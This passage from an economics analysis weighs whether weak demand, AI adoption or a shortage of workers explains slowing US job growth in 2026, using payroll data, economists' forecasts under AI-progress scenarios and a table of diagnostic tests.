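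Menzie Chinn, who writes Econbrowser, advised readers to look past the November figure to the trend, and found private payroll growth slowing in both the BLS and ADP data. Total payroll growth slowed only slightly, averaging 69,000 jobs a month from December 2025 to May 2026 and 58,000 a month from June to November. The difference adds up to 64,000 jobs over six months, far less than the sampling error of ±215,200 in a single six-month change. Goldman's estimate of underlying job growth fell from 124,000 a month to 35,000 after one report, a drop that reflects the volatility of such estimates more than the state of the economy.

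Slower pay growth, fewer quits and more involuntary part-time work fit this reading well, but spending does not. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, and Chinn himself wrote in November that momentum in demand "seems sustained".

Removing AI investment from the figures weakens the spending evidence but doesn't overturn it. AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to GDP growth in early 2026, before subtracting imports. Without that full point, growth would have averaged about 2.2% over the last two quarters, still above the 1.4% trend. AI would have to be contributing almost two points for the rest of the economy to be growing only at trend. That can't be ruled out, because investment accelerated in the third quarter and the one-point estimate excludes any spending by people who made money on AI shares.

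On present evidence, a shortage of workers explains more of the totals than AI or weak demand does. AI probably explains some of the weakness in junior office hiring. A slowdown in demand looks more like a risk for 2027 than something already happening in 2026, though slower wage growth is a reason to take it seriously.

### Unemployment as an alarm

Forecasts for 2027 show how little unemployment may reveal about the job market. Carbonaro reports the following:

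| Forecaster | Jobs a month in 2027 | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | 137,000 or more | about 4.1% |
| Philadelphia Fed survey of forecasters | 62,800 | 4.3% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 31,000 | 4.5% |

The highest job forecast is more than four times the lowest, but the unemployment forecasts differ by only 0.4 percentage points. J.P. Morgan's forecast already looks dated, because it was based on a three-month average of 137,000 that the November report cut to 47,000.

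Economists expect something similar for AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked them what would happen to the economy by 2030 under three scenarios for AI progress. AI remains an assistant if progress is slow and becomes a collaborator if it is moderate. If progress is rapid, AI does years of research in days, outperforms administrative staff and can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only once AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance.

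As Money and Banking describes the results, the median forecasts of unemployment barely differed between the scenarios. Forecast employment and participation also changed little within five years, with larger effects over decades. However, the forecasts showed the labour share falling several points further by 2030 under rapid progress than under slow progress.

A signal that looks almost the same in every scenario makes a poor alarm. Suppose unemployment has a 30% chance of exceeding 5.5% in 2030 under rapid progress and a 20% chance otherwise (both figures are invented). Starting from the survey's 14%, a rate above 5.5% would raise the probability of rapid progress to

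(0.14 × 0.30) / (0.14 × 0.30 + 0.86 × 0.20) ≈ 20%

If unemployment stayed below 5.5%, the probability would fall only to about 12%. So an unemployment rate of 4.0% is very weak evidence that AI is progressing slowly.

The survey also suggests that measuring AI's abilities won't settle the matter. Disagreement about what those abilities would do to the economy explained about 16% of the variation in forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, roughly 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable AI will become.

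Economists have no experience of rapid AI progress to base these expectations on. The individual forecasts behind the medians also varied widely, most of all for the rapid scenario. If unemployment jumped to 8%, AI would still be one possible explanation. But policymakers who wait for such a jump may not respond until long after AI has changed the economy.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz suggest watching measures that differ between the scenarios, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI. Experts expect that share to reach about 18% by 2030, up from at most 5.4% in late 2024. Tracking it would show earlier how far AI has spread, but not whether AI was replacing workers. To detect replacement, they suggest following flows of workers between jobs, unemployment and inactivity.

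### Results and what would change them

The table gives the result of each test at the start of December 2026 and the future readings that would favour each cause.

| Test | Result so far | Would favour weak demand | Would favour AI | Would favour scarce workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data revisions | 760,000 jobs added in the year to November; November's loss is within the margin of error | BEA and BLS revise both output and jobs down | BLS revises jobs down and output holds | Jobs hold and population estimates fall |
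| Output and unemployment | Growth above trend; unemployment down to 4.0% | Growth below trend for several quarters and rising unemployment | Growth at or above trend with more people out of work | Growth near a low trend with flat or falling unemployment |
| Participation and employment rates | Participation down 0.7 points, perhaps partly because of new population controls; prime-age employment steady to March | Prime-age employment falls in most kinds of work | Employment falls mainly among people in exposed jobs or seeking a first one | Prime-age employment holds or rises |
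| Productivity and hours | Productivity up 2.1% in a year in the first estimate, 2.4% after revision; longer workweeks | Workweeks shorten and productivity slows | Productivity stays high after firms resume hiring | Workweeks stay long and firms keep reporting unfilled jobs |
| Prices, pay and labour share | Pay up 3.0%, inflation near 4%, labour share falling | Pay and prices both slow | Labour share keeps falling after the upturn matures | Pay rises faster than prices |
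| Vacancies, hiring and layoffs | Openings up to 4.6%, hires flat at 3.4%, layoffs at 1% | Openings fall and layoffs rise in most industries | Openings fall mainly in exposed occupations | Openings stay high, hires stay low and quits rise |
| Return of lost jobs | No recession since 2020, so no result | Jobs return as orders recover | Orders recover, but the same work needs fewer people | Employers advertise the old jobs but can't fill them |
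| Exposure to AI | A gap among young workers; white-collar openings up in October | The gap closes as demand recovers | The gap widens and reaches older workers | Employers compete for beginners in exposed jobs too |
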